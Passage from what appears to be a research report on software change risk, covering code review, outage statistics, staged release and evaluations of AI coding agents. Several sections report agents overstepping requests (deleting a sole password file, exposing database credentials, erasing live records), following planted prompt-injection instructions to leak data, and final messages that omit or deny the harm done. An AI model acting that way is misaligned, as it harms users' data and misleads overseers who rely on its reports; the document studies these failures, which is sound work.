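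A convincing test would take projects whose developers add changes directly and require a reviewer for every change in a randomly chosen half of them. Thompson calls this the ideal experiment but considers it difficult and possibly too expensive. Newer research has not yet provided comparable evidence. Schulte and colleagues matched 71 changes that had introduced bugs with 71 others from about the same time, but say that such data can hardly establish causes. *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction* (2026) uses methods designed to separate causes from correlations, but it examines the effect of tests and treats review only as an intermediate step.

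In laboratory experiments, a single reader usually finds 20% to 40% of the errors in software, and most reviewed changes in LibreOffice had only one reviewer. Finding errors alone would therefore probably not halve their number. But review can also reduce errors in ways the experiments do not measure. Reviewers can reject a bad change, and programmers may take more care when they know a colleague will read their work. Bavota and Russo suggest this extra care as one reason why reviewed code was easier to read.

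Better tools can also make review more effective. Yu and colleagues tested a tool that shows reviewers how experienced a change's author is and how many bugs the affected files have had. In an experiment with 48 people, those who used it were better at finding defects, though not significantly faster.

Reviewed changes in LibreOffice had half as many traceable bugs as unreviewed ones, but review alone may not have caused the whole difference. The biases point in both directions, so the effect of review could also be larger. For ordinary review by one colleague, a value of *r* between about 20% and 50% seems reasonable. In the earlier illustration, review would then reduce the number of damaging changes from 40 a year to between 20 and 32 at a company with no other checks.

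## Changes to live services and the checks made during release

Code review happens before a change takes effect, but companies that run online services also check changes during release. They release a change to a few machines, watch what happens, and undo it if something goes wrong. These checks don't require anyone to read the code, so they could catch errors in AI-written code that no person has reviewed. How many errors the checks must catch depends on how often changes cause problems, and the best evidence on that comes from changes that people made.

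### How many outages begin with a change

Changes to live systems trigger about two thirds of outages at Google. Google's engineers analyze outages in *postmortems*, which record the trigger (the event that set the outage off) and the root cause (the underlying fault). Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017. New versions of programs triggered 37% of the outages, configuration changes 31%, changes in user behavior 9%, and hardware 2%. Google's *Introduction* to its methods for running live systems attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes, but this figure may come from some of the same outages, so it is not independent confirmation.

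An outage triggered by a change in user behavior may come from an error that has been in the code for years.

Public reports give a lower share. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used news stories and companies' own accounts to find 597 unplanned outages between 2009 and 2015 at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Netflix and Dropbox. The reports explained only 242 of the outages, and the researchers tagged each of those with one or more causes. Upgrades played a part in 54 of the explained outages (22%) and configuration problems in 34 (14%). Seven outages had both tags, so 81 (33%) had at least one. The paper gives lower figures, 16% for upgrades and 10% for configuration, because it uses percentages of the 340 tags rather than of the 242 outages.

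That share is probably too low. Gunawi and colleagues tagged only what a report stated explicitly, and they did not trace bugs to the releases that introduced them. Including the outages tagged as bugs raises the share to nearly half. Other errors inflate the share, since the upgrades include work on power equipment, and a few configuration problems arose without anybody editing the configuration.

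*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) uses the internal records of three large services to study 138 failures that users could have noticed. At two of the services, the largest cause was error by operators, the staff who run the live system. Operators made most of these errors while changing something, such as upgrading software or replacing hardware, and only a few while fixing another problem. At the third, network problems caused 76% of failures. The researchers think other failures were rare there because the service had simpler, better-tested software and more spare machines, and its staff changed it less often.

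Gunawi and colleagues attribute only 4% of outages to human error, but they used that tag only when a report explicitly blamed a person, and they had a separate tag for wrong configurations. Most of the operator errors in the older study were wrong configurations, so the 4% figure does not show that operators had become much more careful since.

None of these figures measures how risky a change is, because they leave out the total number of changes. If a company makes 10,000 changes in a year and seven of them each cause an outage, the risk per change is 0.07%, even if those seven outages are 70% of the company's total for the year.

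### How many changes fail

The best-known change failure rates come from DORA, a research group at Google that used to survey software professionals every year. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) defines the rate as the share of deployments that require immediate intervention, such as a *rollback* (a return to the previous version) or an urgent repair. A deployment releases one or more changes to the live system. Nearly 5,000 people answered the survey in June and July 2025. The table's figures come from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, except for the second row, which is the remainder.

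| Share of deployments that failed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0–2% | 8.5% |
| 2–8% | about 26% |
| 8–16% | 26% |
| More than 16% | 39.5% |

The median answer is therefore between 8% and 16%. The *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report* from DX, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, uses a lower industry benchmark of 4%.

Survey answers are less reliable than counts because respondents may be guessing and may disagree about what requires immediate intervention. But a company's own records can also be wrong. Oppenheimer and colleagues had planned to run a few database queries, but operators had often filled in the forms incorrectly. The fields for a problem's cause and for whether it had affected customers often contradicted the operators' own descriptions, so the researchers read every description themselves.

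Deployments also contain different numbers of changes. If one change in a hundred needs an urgent repair, a team that deploys each change separately has a failure rate of 1%. A team that deploys ten at a time has a rate of almost 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰), although its changes are equally good. Almost a quarter of the respondents deployed less than once a month, so many of their deployments probably contained dozens of changes. This could partly explain why, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, teams with more frequent deployments report lower failure rates.

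In the formula, a failure rate per deployment overestimates the failure rate for a single change, and it overestimates the rate of damage by even more. About 21% of respondents said their teams recover from a failed deployment in under an hour, which often leaves little time for a material loss. Another 15% said recovery takes more than a week.

DORA also found that greater AI use was correlated with faster delivery of changes and more *instability*, which it measures by the change failure rate and the share of deployments that are unplanned responses to an incident. This correlation in survey data provides little evidence about coding agents, because 61% of the developers surveyed had never interacted with an AI agent, according to the journalist Jennifer Riggins (interviewed in Coelho, 2026, *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins*). There is no newer edition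 because DORA decided not to run a survey in 2026 (Circei, 2026, *DORA Is Pausing the Survey*).

DX's more recent data show that change failure rates have become more volatile, with rates at many organisations rising or falling by as much as three percentage points. The data suggest that an average can hide these shifts. DX believes that AI amplified this volatility but did not create it.

### Configuration and one-off scripts

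Configuration is the set of values a program reads that control its behavior, such as which database it contacts or how many requests it accepts. Changing one of these values can affect every machine in a service at once, even though it looks safer than changing the program because the edit may be a single number.

Online services keep spare machines, so when one machine breaks, another takes over and users notice nothing. At one of the three services Oppenheimer and colleagues studied, 296 recorded component failures led to only 40 failures that users could have noticed. Hardware and software broke more often than operators made errors, but spare machines hid far fewer of the operator errors, because operators tend to edit files that affect all or much of the service. In the formula, *m* is therefore higher for operator errors than for most others.

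A configuration change can also be correct in itself and still cause an outage. Gunawi and colleagues describe a service that added servers and network capacity without raising the load limit in a safety mechanism. In another case, an operator made a valid change to a server setting, and a reviewer looking at the changed line would have found nothing wrong with it. However, every client program treated the new value as invalid and requested it again, and these repeated queries overwhelmed the database.

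Configuration is also harder to test than the program itself. Companies usually test software on separate machines, but Oppenheimer and colleagues found that these tend to be set up slightly differently from the live ones, even when people try to match them. Engineers may therefore learn a lot about a program from these tests but very little about the live system's configuration.

Maintenance scripts for live systems have some of the same problems. In one outage that Gunawi and colleagues collected, a faulty upgrade script reinstalled some machines that held data in use. The researchers comment that automation reduces operators' errors but moves some errors into the automation itself. A script can also repeat a mistake on hundreds of machines before anyone reacts, whereas a person typing commands might stop after the first machine.

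Neither study gives an error rate for configuration changes and scripts, because neither counted the ones that caused no trouble. People get 1% to 5% of steps wrong in other kinds of work, which is a reasonable starting point for *e*.

### Checks that need no reader

Suppose a coding agent changes how the mail-order company's website calculates shipping costs, and the site runs on 200 servers. A careful release could go as follows:

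1. **Dry run.** The release software lists what it is about to do without doing it, for example "replace the shipping module on 200 servers". If the list also includes "delete the order table", something is wrong.
2. **Automated tests.** A program runs the new code on examples with known answers, such as a 2 kg parcel that should cost $8 to send.
3. **Small release.** Two of the 200 servers get the new version, and 1% of customers use it.
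4. **Automatic comparison.** Software compares those two servers with the other 198, looking at failed orders, response times and perhaps the average shipping charge.
5. **Rollback or expansion.** If the difference exceeds a limit, the software restores the old version. Otherwise it continues to 20 servers, then 100, then all of them.

Google recommends automating gradual releases, problem detection and rollbacks, partly because people tire and stop paying attention when they repeat a task. It says automation makes releases safer and faster, but gives no figures.

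The dry run is the most useful of these for the customer script. Suppose it lists 400 pairs of records that the script marks as duplicates. The employee who made the request can see that a Robert and an Anna aren't duplicates without being able to read code. In a sense this is still a review, but many more people can judge a script's effects than its code. Reading 400 pairs is tedious, though, and the employee will probably miss some mistakes. A company can also set an automatic rule, such as blocking any script that would delete more than 1% of customers. Both checks rely on the dry run, which shows only what the script would do to today's data.

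Automatic comparison needs enough traffic to work. If one order in 1,000 normally fails and the new version doubles this rate, about 20 of the first 10,000 orders on the two servers will fail instead of the usual 10. If the software rolls back at 18 or more failures, it will catch the bad version about 70% of the time and raise a false alarm for about 1.4% of good versions. After 40,000 orders, a limit of 58 failures would catch the bad version about 99% of the time, with fewer false alarms. However, waiting for more orders exposes more customers to the faulty version.

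Software that monitors more measurements raises more false alarms. With ten independent measurements and a 1.4% chance of a false alarm on each, about 13% of good versions would trigger at least one. Staff who see this many may start to ignore them or relax the limits.

An error that affects one order in 100,000 would probably not appear in the first 10,000 orders, and even if it did, one extra failure would not exceed the limit. The comparison would also miss an error that changes none of the measurements. If the new version charges a few customers too much and a few others too little, the orders still go through and the average charge stays the same.

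When staged release catches an error, it greatly reduces the harm. Google sets an *error budget* for each service, which is the amount of failure it will tolerate. A service that should be available 99.99% of the time can be down for about 53 minutes a year. If a bad change stops all 200 of a service's servers for an hour, it uses up the whole budget. If it stops only two of them for an hour and customers on the rest notice nothing, it uses the equivalent of 36 seconds. The formula for damaging changes counts each case as one damaging change, so it understates the benefit of staged release.

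### How many failures could these checks prevent?

Oppenheimer and colleagues went through 40 failures at one service and asked which techniques could have prevented each one or made it less serious.

| Technique | Failures it could have prevented or reduced |
|---|---|
| More tests on the live system | 26 of 40 |
| Better monitoring and error reporting | More than 10 of 40 |
| More spare equipment | 9 of 40 |

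Tests on the live system imitate a user, for example by posting a news article and checking that it appears, or by sending an email and checking that it arrives promptly. Such tests can catch errors that depend on how parts of the system work together. In one of the failures, an upgrade to the email software changed the format of its queries to the user database. The queries failed, and the software kept repeating them until the database became overloaded, which brought down every service that used it. Tests of the email software before release had missed the problem because it only arose with the existing database. Operators fixed it by rolling back the upgrade and restarting the machines.

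The 26 failures are 65% of the total, but this isn't an estimate of *r*. The researchers already knew how each failure had happened, which made it easier to think of a test that would have caught it. They tried to allow for this by considering only tests that somebody might reasonably have written. Some tests would only have shortened a failure. On the other hand, the service already used some testing and monitoring, so the figures show only the benefit of adding more. The researchers add that these tests are hard to write and that programmers must revise them whenever the service changes.

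Gunawi and colleagues' collection of outages includes many upgrades that presumably passed tests and then failed at full scale. One update exposed a memory error that appeared only under heavy use. These cases show that testing before release is not enough, but they can't be used to estimate how often tests miss errors, because the collection includes only errors that got past every check. Calculating *r* would also require a count of the bad changes that the checks stopped.

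A failure also does less harm when service is restored quickly. Google reports that engineers who follow a written emergency plan restore service roughly three times as fast as those who improvise. Such plans may be especially useful for operator errors, which Oppenheimer and colleagues found often took much longer to repair than other failures.

DORA found that organisations with good internal platforms, the shared tools that developers use to build and release software, performed better despite having more instability. (The original text mistakenly said "stability" instead of "instability".) DORA suggests that fast, easy recovery leads teams to accept more failures. This is a sensible trade if the failures are brief and reversible, but could be a bad one if some destroy data.

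Companies are already adjusting their release checks to the volume of AI-assisted work. Spotify changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity after its monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

### Approval before release

Some companies require people outside the team to approve a change before its release. According to Google, when a separate operations team controls these approvals, it tends to add a check for every problem that has ever caused an outage, and the list can become arbitrarily long. Developers soon learn to avoid the checks by announcing fewer "launches" and making more "incremental updates" and "flag flips" (turning on a feature that is already in the released code), or by dividing a product so that fewer of its features need approval.

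This is an experienced manager's account of a common pattern, not a measurement of failure rates. If it is accurate, strict approval could hide many risky changes from approvers without much changing the total number. An approver who sees only a summary of a change is also unlikely to notice an error like the one in the email upgrade, which was in the format of a query.

Google instead bases the decision on how much a service has failed. Developers can release as fast as they like while the service is within its error budget, the amount of failure allowed each quarter. Once failures have used up the budget, releases can stop for the rest of the quarter. This avoids arguments about how risky each change looks, but it slows releases only after several failures or one serious one. It therefore works well for brief outages but badly for mistakes that would be unacceptable even once.

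### Errors that staged release cannot contain

Staged release assumes that a faulty change harms only the machines running it, and that removing the change ends the harm. The first assumption did not hold for the email upgrade because every machine used the same database. Even a few machines repeating their queries might have slowed the database for everyone.

Rolling back a faulty program stops it from deleting more data or paying more of the wrong suppliers, but does not restore the lost data or return the money. Releasing the program to 1% of accounts first still helps. A company that would have sent 10,000 wrong payments sends 100, and has to ask only those recipients for its money back.

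Staged release can fail completely to limit data corruption that goes unnoticed for long enough. Suppose a release reaches every server after three days, but nobody notices for three months that some addresses have lost their apartment numbers. By then, the fault has affected as many records as it would have without stages. A backup from last week will contain the damaged addresses, and restoring one from three months ago would lose all the correct changes made since. Oppenheimer and colleagues describe a similarly quiet failure, in which an operator configured an email server not to run a program it needed to check who had sent each message. The server discarded users' newsgroup posts without any error message, and the problem was discovered when users noticed that posts were missing.

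Some destructive commands are dangerous only because of something that happened elsewhere. One of the services that Oppenheimer and colleagues studied kept its records of past problems in a database, with a copy on a second machine. The tape backup had not run for a year and a half, and staff gave it low priority because they had the copy. One night the disk with the original failed. Later that night, before anyone noticed, an operator reinstalled the second machine and erased the only remaining copy. A dry run would have shown only a routine reinstallation of one machine. To prevent the loss, the operator would have needed a check, immediately before the command ran, that another copy of the data still existed.

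The customer script runs once, on one database, so it can't be released to a few servers first. The company could run it on a few records first, but a small trial can easily miss errors. If 2% of the 400 supposed duplicate pairs are really two different people, a trial on four pairs has only an 8% chance of including one, and the company would need about 125 pairs for a 95% chance. Someone would also have to notice that a real customer had disappeared.

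Making the deletion reversible takes less work and is more reliable. The script can mark the older record in each pair as inactive instead of erasing it, and a second script can erase inactive records after 90 days. The father's order still won't arrive on time, but an employee can restore his record when he calls to complain.

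## Tests of generated code that nobody has reviewed

Several companies and research groups have tested AI systems by setting them tasks and judging the results without anyone correcting them first. The failure rates they found range from below 1% to well over half, partly because they count very different things as failures. An untidy change or a formula that won't run can count as one failure, the same as a deleted database, even though only the deleted database is damage.

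### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) tests whether AI-written changes are good enough for the maintainers of open-source projects to merge. Cognition sells a coding agent and trains its own models, one of which appears in the results. More than 20 experienced developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also wrote the grading criteria. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

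In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the eight models listed, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. Kimi K3 scored lowest, at 17.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores are not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. If no change can score more than 100%, an average of 49.1% means that at least 49.1% of Fable's changes passed every blocking criterion, so at most about half had a blocking flaw. If the changes that passed scored 80% on average, about 61% of all changes passed.

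Many blocking flaws would do no harm. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the criteria cover correctness, the quality of the tests, whether the change stays within its task, style, and the project's own standards. Suppose the mail-order company's website overcharges for shipping to islands, and a coding agent writes a fix. A maintainer could reject it for any of these reasons:

- It repeats a calculation that already exists elsewhere in the code. This works today, but someone may later update one copy and forget the other.
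- Its tests would still pass if the bug came back.
- It corrects the website but leaves the same bug in the software for telephone orders, so those customers pay too much, as they did before.
- It corrects the charge for islands but stops charging for shipping everywhere else.

Only the last change causes a loss that the company would otherwise have avoided. The third is typical of what Cognition calls a lack of thoroughness, which the new version of the test penalizes more heavily.

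FrontierCode has no score for human programmers, and some of their accepted work might fail too. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because checks had found subtle problems in the merged version, in one case a security hole. For large and difficult changes, the share with a blocking flaw is therefore a rough upper limit on *e*, the chance that a change contains an error. It is of very little use for estimating *m*, the share of uncaught errors that do material harm.

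OpenAI has measured agents on its own researchers' work, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It estimated how often agents finished a task without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

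The agents' success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The second figure is more relevant here because it concerns operational code for a live system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes it as a 75% failure rate. But a task that needed human help could have ended in anything from a brief question to a complete rewrite. Without that help, an agent that got stuck and stopped would have done no harm, whereas one that released a faulty change might have. The rarer failures can also be more expensive, since an agent that misses a fault in a training run could waste days of computing.

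### Spreadsheet formulas

In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets*, Thorne (2025) gave 20 AI models with different prices the wall task, in which Panko's students had worked out a bid for building a wall. Thorne used a single prompt and allowed no corrections. Four models (20%) got the bids wrong, compared with 35% to 38% of the students' spreadsheets. The task has been in the research literature since the 1990s, so it may have been in some models' training data.

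Thorne deliberately chose hard tasks for the rest of the test. In one, the models had to write a single formula that combined two lists of names, removed duplicates, sorted the names and put surnames first. Only 3 of 17 succeeded. Eight of the other 14 wrote formulas that gave an error message in Excel, which is fairly harmless because there is no result for anyone to use by mistake. The other six apparently produced a wrong or badly formatted list. One of those lists kept a duplicate because two versions of a name were capitalized differently. A company that used it as a mailing list would send someone two catalogs, and nothing would show that the formula was wrong.

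In another task, 4 of 18 models got credit for calculating interest by the "bank method", which Thorne defines in two ways. In the task description, every month has 30 days and the year has 360, but the results section uses the actual number of days in each month. Under the first definition, interest for one month is a twelfth of the annual rate, and five models that Thorne marked wrong had used that formula. A request at work can be just as ambiguous, and a formula that follows the wrong convention will run without warning.

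These models are all out of date, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. The split between formulas that fail visibly and those that return a wrong result without an error is more useful, because an agent that runs its own formulas can fix the visible failures by itself.

### Doing more than the request allowed

A coding agent can complete a task correctly and still do damage. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 500 harmless requests. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old backup but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live database. A careful agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. In this example, three of four agents deleted the password file.

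Qu and colleagues call an action "overeager" if it meets two conditions:

1. The request did not authorize it, either explicitly or by implication.
2. It changed something, or it read from a place that the researchers had listed in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of access keys.

They accepted a scenario only if an agent could complete the task without taking a forbidden action and a scripted reckless agent took more forbidden actions than a scripted cautious one. Each scenario therefore contains at least one opportunity to take a forbidden action, which may not be true of many ordinary tasks.

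The researchers ran about 7,500 tests with four agent products, the programs that give a model its tools and permissions. Three of the models ran in all four products:

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
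| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The percentages under the models are the share of runs with at least one overeager action. OpenHands, which asks before it continues, had by far the lowest rates and completed the most tasks, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate varied by a factor of 25 depending on the product.

The average rate of overeager runs across all combinations was 10.8%, which is probably a slight overestimate. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that only 76% of those the automatic judge had flagged were really overeager, which would bring the average down to about 8%. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario. Reading a password file without permission also counts as overeager, though it may never lead to a loss.

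Clearer instructions may help, though the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. In a separate set of 76 scenarios, the researchers compared requests with and without a paragraph stating what the user allowed. In Claude Code, the paragraph reduced the overeager rate from 16–21% to 0–4%, depending on the model. But in the larger set, where the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, the reduction for the one model they examined more closely was 2.6 percentage points, compared with 17.1 in the set of 76.

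*SNARE* (2026) looks for the same behavior but generates scenarios to provoke it. It reports overeager actions in 19.5% of its tests, almost twice the average that Qu and colleagues found. In one scenario, all four agents exposed a database's passwords when asked only to move the database to a new format.

### Tasks with a planted attack

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate in *AgentS4D*, where the agent completed its task but also did something unsafe in 4,344 of 6,560 runs (66%). Every run contained an attack, with harmful instructions hidden in one place, such as an uploaded document, a web page or the user's own message. The researchers made 328 of these attack versions from 76 ordinary office tasks and ran each version once in each of 20 combinations of agent product and model.

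For each version, they decided in advance what evidence would make a run "unsafe". Either a forbidden attempt or its consequence was enough, so an attempt that did no harm still counted. The evidence could appear in the agent's messages, its commands, the files it changed or the records of the services it contacted. The forbidden actions included leaking data, destroying files and sending messages outside the company.

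The 66% therefore does not estimate how often agents cause harm in ordinary work. It matters most for agents that read material from outsiders. For example, the agent that removes duplicate customer records might read a comments field that customers fill in, and someone could put instructions there.

The test also shows that completing a task is no evidence that it was done safely. Of the 4,461 unsafe runs, 97% completed the task. In 810 of them, the researchers' software found signs of the unsafe behavior only in earlier steps and none in the delivered result. An employee who opened the finished document would probably have seen nothing wrong. The figure of 810 is approximate because no person has checked how accurately the software assigns evidence to steps.

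### Replays of real incidents

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) recreates publicly reported cases of harm by AI agents offline, using artificial data. Each of the 108 replays has a version with the hazard blamed in the report, and nearly all have a matching version without it. In one replay, the user reports a broken search function, and the software's test suite uses the same database as the live website. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair erases 1,206 live records. In the matching version, the tests use a temporary database. A program, not the agent or another model, then checks whether the records are still there.

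Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek attempted each version three times. They did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of sessions without it. This is good evidence that the hazards caused the harm, though the researchers found flaws in the comparison version of seven replays.

Wang and colleagues also say they reproduced the reported harm in 89% of the replays. That figure includes replays that succeeded only with older or weaker models, or only after the researchers revised the replay. In the main tests, the five models did harm at least once in 57 of the 108 replays (53%).

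The replays measure how often an agent does harm when a hazard is present, not how often hazards occur. If one task in 100 contained a hazard like these and agents did no harm in the rest, they would do harm in two or three tasks in 1,000. Agents may do harm more often with these hazards than with hazards in general, because each came from an incident in which an agent had already gone wrong.

The harm was also very unevenly distributed. The researchers ran ten replays of destructive actions in two commercial products, Codex CLI and Claude Code, with approval prompts turned off. Each product caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions, all from the same replay, in which the agent copies photo files that are really empty placeholders and then deletes the originals. Both products failed that replay every time and never caused harm in the other nine, so the 10% average would be a poor forecast for any single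 replay.

### How these errors differ from human ones

Human error rates partly reflect slips, which a person might not repeat on another attempt. Agents' harmful actions seem to be much more repeatable. Wang and colleagues took 208 sessions that had ended in harm, went back to the first harmful step and let the same model choose again five times. Only 14 sessions (7%) turned out to be rare slips. They then repeated the step with one thing changed each time:

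- In 63 sessions, removing the request for the harmful step, or the pressure to take it, at least halved the harm.
- In 53 sessions, a warning about the hazard did so, whether it came early or just before the step, which suggests that the agent had not noticed the danger.
- In 42 sessions, the agent kept doing harm whatever the researchers changed, even after a warning.

The customer script fits the first two descriptions. The employee asked for records to be deleted, and the agent read no warning that relatives can share an address. Running the same agent again would probably produce the same script. But correcting the cause of such a repeatable error can prevent it in every later run. In another test, a note that named both the hazard and its consequence reduced the sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm to 1 of 40. With an unrelated note of the same length, the five models did harm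 in 83% to 98% of sessions.

Different models also make the same errors. All five models did harm in 18 of the replays and none did in 51, so they disagreed on only 39. Differences between replays explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models explained 2%. In Thorne's results, the four models that got the wall task wrong came from four companies but gave only two different bids for a brick wall, £2,371.20 and £1,996.80. On a logic puzzle, 12 of 16 models gave the same wrong answer. This much agreement could mean that the answer key was wrong, but the paper says that the puzzle has a single correct solution.

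Different people also make the same mistakes, as the students who overlooked the crew size did. The research does not compare people and models on the same tasks closely enough to show whether people's or models' errors overlap more. Still, a company that has a second model check the first model's work should not assume that the two models' errors are independent, even if the models come from different companies.

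Models may notice different errors from people when they check a spreadsheet. Thorne gave 20 models a spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. On average they found 67% of the errors, though the worst found only 2 and the best found all 12. People found 60% in earlier experiments with other spreadsheets. The better models usually noticed formulas that used the wrong logic, but many models overlooked spelling mistakes and a price of 50 that should have been 500. People tend to be better at noticing slips than logic errors, which suggests that a person and a model could each catch errors the other misses. However, the professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment often missed a limit that was also wrong by a factor of ten, so the difference between people and models may be smaller than it seems.

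Overeager actions do not clearly fit any of Panko's categories of slips, logic errors and omissions. A person building a spreadsheet is unlikely to delete a colleague's files, because the work does not involve touching them, but an agent that can run any command could do so during any task. An inspector who reads only the finished code will not see what the agent deleted while writing it.

Agents also give unreliable accounts of their work. In the replays, Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49. The students who built spreadsheets were overconfident too, but they could not see their mistakes. An agent's message may omit something recorded in its command log, so a company can check the message against the log.

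### Why the rates differ from those in use

The choice of tasks can change the failure rate more than the choice of model does. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) lists results for two versions of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Six models scored between 88% and 93% on version 2.1 and between 20% and 58% on version 4. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed 10% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 42% in version 4. Test designers have good reason to prefer the harder version, because a test that every model passes is no use for comparing them. But a company whose agents mostly do routine work would greatly overestimate their failure rate if it relied on that version.

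Results also go out of date within months. OpenAI's estimate for tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. Wang and colleagues later tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of their replays. It did harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same replays.

An agent at work can usually run its code and try again. Eight of Thorne's 17 models wrote name formulas that gave error messages. If all eight had been able to retry and had fixed their formulas, 11 models would have been right instead of three. But an agent can also stop too soon. In 1,750 runs that Jarmak describes, one model submitted finished work every time but solved only 44% of the tasks. On a live system, running the tests can also do harm, as it did when the agents erased the website's records.

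Some of these rates may be lower than they would be in real work. The median session in the replays lasted between 3 and 12 turns, depending on the model, while an agent at work may continue for hours and accumulate misunderstandings. Of the 12 replays in which no model caused the reported harm, seven involved destructive commands or cloud systems. The public reports of those incidents describe the command that caused the damage but little of what led up to it, so the replays may have left out whatever caused the original agent's mistake.

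## What happened after AI-written changes were merged

Tests show how agents fail on tasks chosen for testing. To find out how often agents' errors cause problems in ordinary work, researchers need records of both the problems and the total number of changes or sessions they came from. Only a few sources have both.

### Follow-up fixes

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made the most careful count of repairs to AI-written code. They used AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five coding agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code). They kept merged changes to projects that at least 500 GitHub users had starred (bookmarked), and could follow 4,505 of these changes for a full 30 days.

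The first count was of possible fixes, meaning any later change to the same files within 30 days that was labeled "fix" in AIDev. Suppose that on Monday an agent changes how the mail-order company calculates shipping. If someone corrects the new rate for islands on Thursday, that is a genuine follow-up fix, but if they repair an older bug in the same file, that is only a possible fix.

Of the 4,505 changes, 1,032 had a possible fix. To find the genuine fixes, two researchers labeled 50 pairs of changes by hand and agreed on 45. An AI judge labeled the remaining pairs, which left 203 changes (4.5%) with a fix. One researcher then rechecked a sample, in which 54 of the 60 fixes the judge had confirmed were genuine. That would lower the rate to 4.1%.

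Half of the fixes came in the first week and the other half over the next 23 days, so a longer study would have found more fixes.

The researchers also compared agents' changes with people's changes from the same period, which ended in June 2025. A fix followed 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.68%) and 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.34%). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39), so agents' true odds could be only slightly higher than people's or more than double.

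Even this comparison may make agents look worse than they were. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched for fixes only among the pull requests in AIDev, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) describes the dataset's human pull requests as a sample. People opened 89% of the fixes to human changes but only 27% of the fixes to agent changes, which were mostly fixed by the same agent. Leaving out some human pull requests therefore misses a larger share of the fixes to human changes. The paper does not give the sample's share of all human pull requests, but if it were half, adding the rest would raise the rates to roughly 4.7% for agents and 4.4% for people, removing most of the gap.

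Agents and people may also have worked on different tasks. Within a project, an agent change that took ten times as many commits as another had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Task difficulty probably explains part of this, because harder tasks take more attempts and are easier to get wrong.

The most recent of these changes date from July 2025, so the agents are now well out of date. The sample sizes for individual agents also differ widely. The 5.5% rate for Codex is based on 2,049 changes, while the 3.2% rate for Claude Code is based on two fixes among 63 changes.

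### Reverts and traced bugs

Other studies suggest that agents' changes are no worse than people's. Kraishan tracked merged changes from AIDev for 90 days and found a revert rate of 11.5% for human changes, 6.1% for Codex, 14.5% for Devin, and between 10.5% and 12.5% for the other three agents. Codex had the lowest revert rate in this study, although it had the highest rate of follow-up fixes in the other.

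However, Kraishan counted a change as reverted if the message of any later commit to the file it had altered most mentioned a revert. That commit may have undone something else, and a frequently edited file will collect such messages whoever wrote the original change. The Codex figure is also hard to compare with the human one because the two sets of changes came from different mixes of projects. The human changes came from 810 projects, which had 9,750 agent pull requests in total, so at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from other projects, which may have been less active.

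Khosravani and Mockus provide somewhat newer evidence in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026). They searched more than 180 million code repositories for commits that carry an agent's signature, and compared revert rates for commits made up to about November 2025.

| Agent | Agent's commits that were reverted | Human commits in the same projects |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% |
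| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% |

The human rates here are about a tenth of Kraishan's, partly because a pull request can contain many commits and probably also because Kraishan's method counted unrelated reverts. The agents may have had easier work than the humans. Messages suggested a bug fix in 55% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 42% of human commits, and a small fix may be less likely to need reverting than a new feature.

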